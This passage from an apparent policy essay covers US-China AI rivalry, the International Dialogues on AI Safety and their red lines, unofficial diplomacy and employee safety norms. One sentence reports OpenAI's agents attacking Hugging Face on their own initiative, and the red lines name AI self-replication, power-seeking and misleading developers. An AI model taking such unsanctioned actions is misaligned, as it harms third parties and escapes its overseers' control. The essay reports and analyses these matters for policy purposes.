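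The two governments cannot both be ahead, so mutual understanding could not completely remove this conflict. How much it hinders a slowdown depends on what China would do if American companies held back. ChinaTalk examines the common assumption that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed and take the lead. It compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, because they learn from American models, copy methods that Americans have already shown to work, and read American research. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind the United States instead of six or seven.

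If American companies delayed their releases by six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

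This is a good answer to people who say that any slowdown would let China win, but it depends on a guess about companies that have never had to manage without American models and might become more inventive if they had to. It also offers China little reassurance, because stopping distillation and protecting model weights, which would make an American slowdown safer for America, are among the measures that Global Times called containment.

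### Building a common outlook

Scientists have tried to build trust between the two countries without waiting for their governments. The best-known effort is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings like the Pugwash conferences. It began in England in 2023 and has brought together leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist.

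Participants at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on five red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or repeatedly mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these things. In Venice that September, they called for countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, for developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and for research on verification. A further statement, in Shanghai in July 2025, urged countries to set red lines that others could verify.

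These statements show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on more than general principles. The participants were unlikely to represent all their colleagues, since scientists who think the dangers are exaggerated have less reason to attend. Participants who agreed on the text could also disagree about whether anyone had crossed a red line. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative, but the Beijing statement concerns cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and Amodei describes the economic damage from the attack as minimal.

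Other unofficial contacts are closer to government. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip they took to China about two weeks before the presidents' May summit. They presented American concerns about losing control of AI and listened to Chinese experts. Since the Mythos model had already alarmed both governments, it is hard to know whether such visits helped bring about the official talks.

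A shared vocabulary would make these conversations more useful. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests organising the official dialogue around the three categories in the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by people outside government, malfunctions of advanced systems, and risks to society as a whole. The report is a good source of common terms because experts nominated by both countries advised on its first edition. Common definitions would also help officials using an incident channel, who need to know whether a warning concerns a criminal using AI or an AI system that nobody controls.

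*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two governments exchange technical practices without negotiating principles, and keep export controls off the agenda. ÓhÉigeartaigh et al. recommend a similar approach. But it would suit the United States better than China, because export controls were the topic Chinese officials most wanted to discuss in Geneva.

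Each country also needs people with the authority to have these conversations. China launched its counterpart to the Western safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has a body with clear responsibility for evaluating frontier AI. Even if experts agree on what a dangerous capability is, there may be nobody in either country who can turn their definition into policy.

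Professional norms can affect companies more directly, because employees may refuse to do work they consider wrong. In 2018 over 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military footage, and some resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. China Daily reports that 17 companies in China have made voluntary safety commitments coordinated by an industry alliance, though promises by managers do not show that staff would defend the same norms.

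The Google protest worked partly because skilled engineers were hard to replace. But in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. As AI systems do more of the engineering, companies will depend less on individual employees, and threats to resign will be less effective. Employees who want to establish safety norms may therefore have more influence now than they will in a few years.
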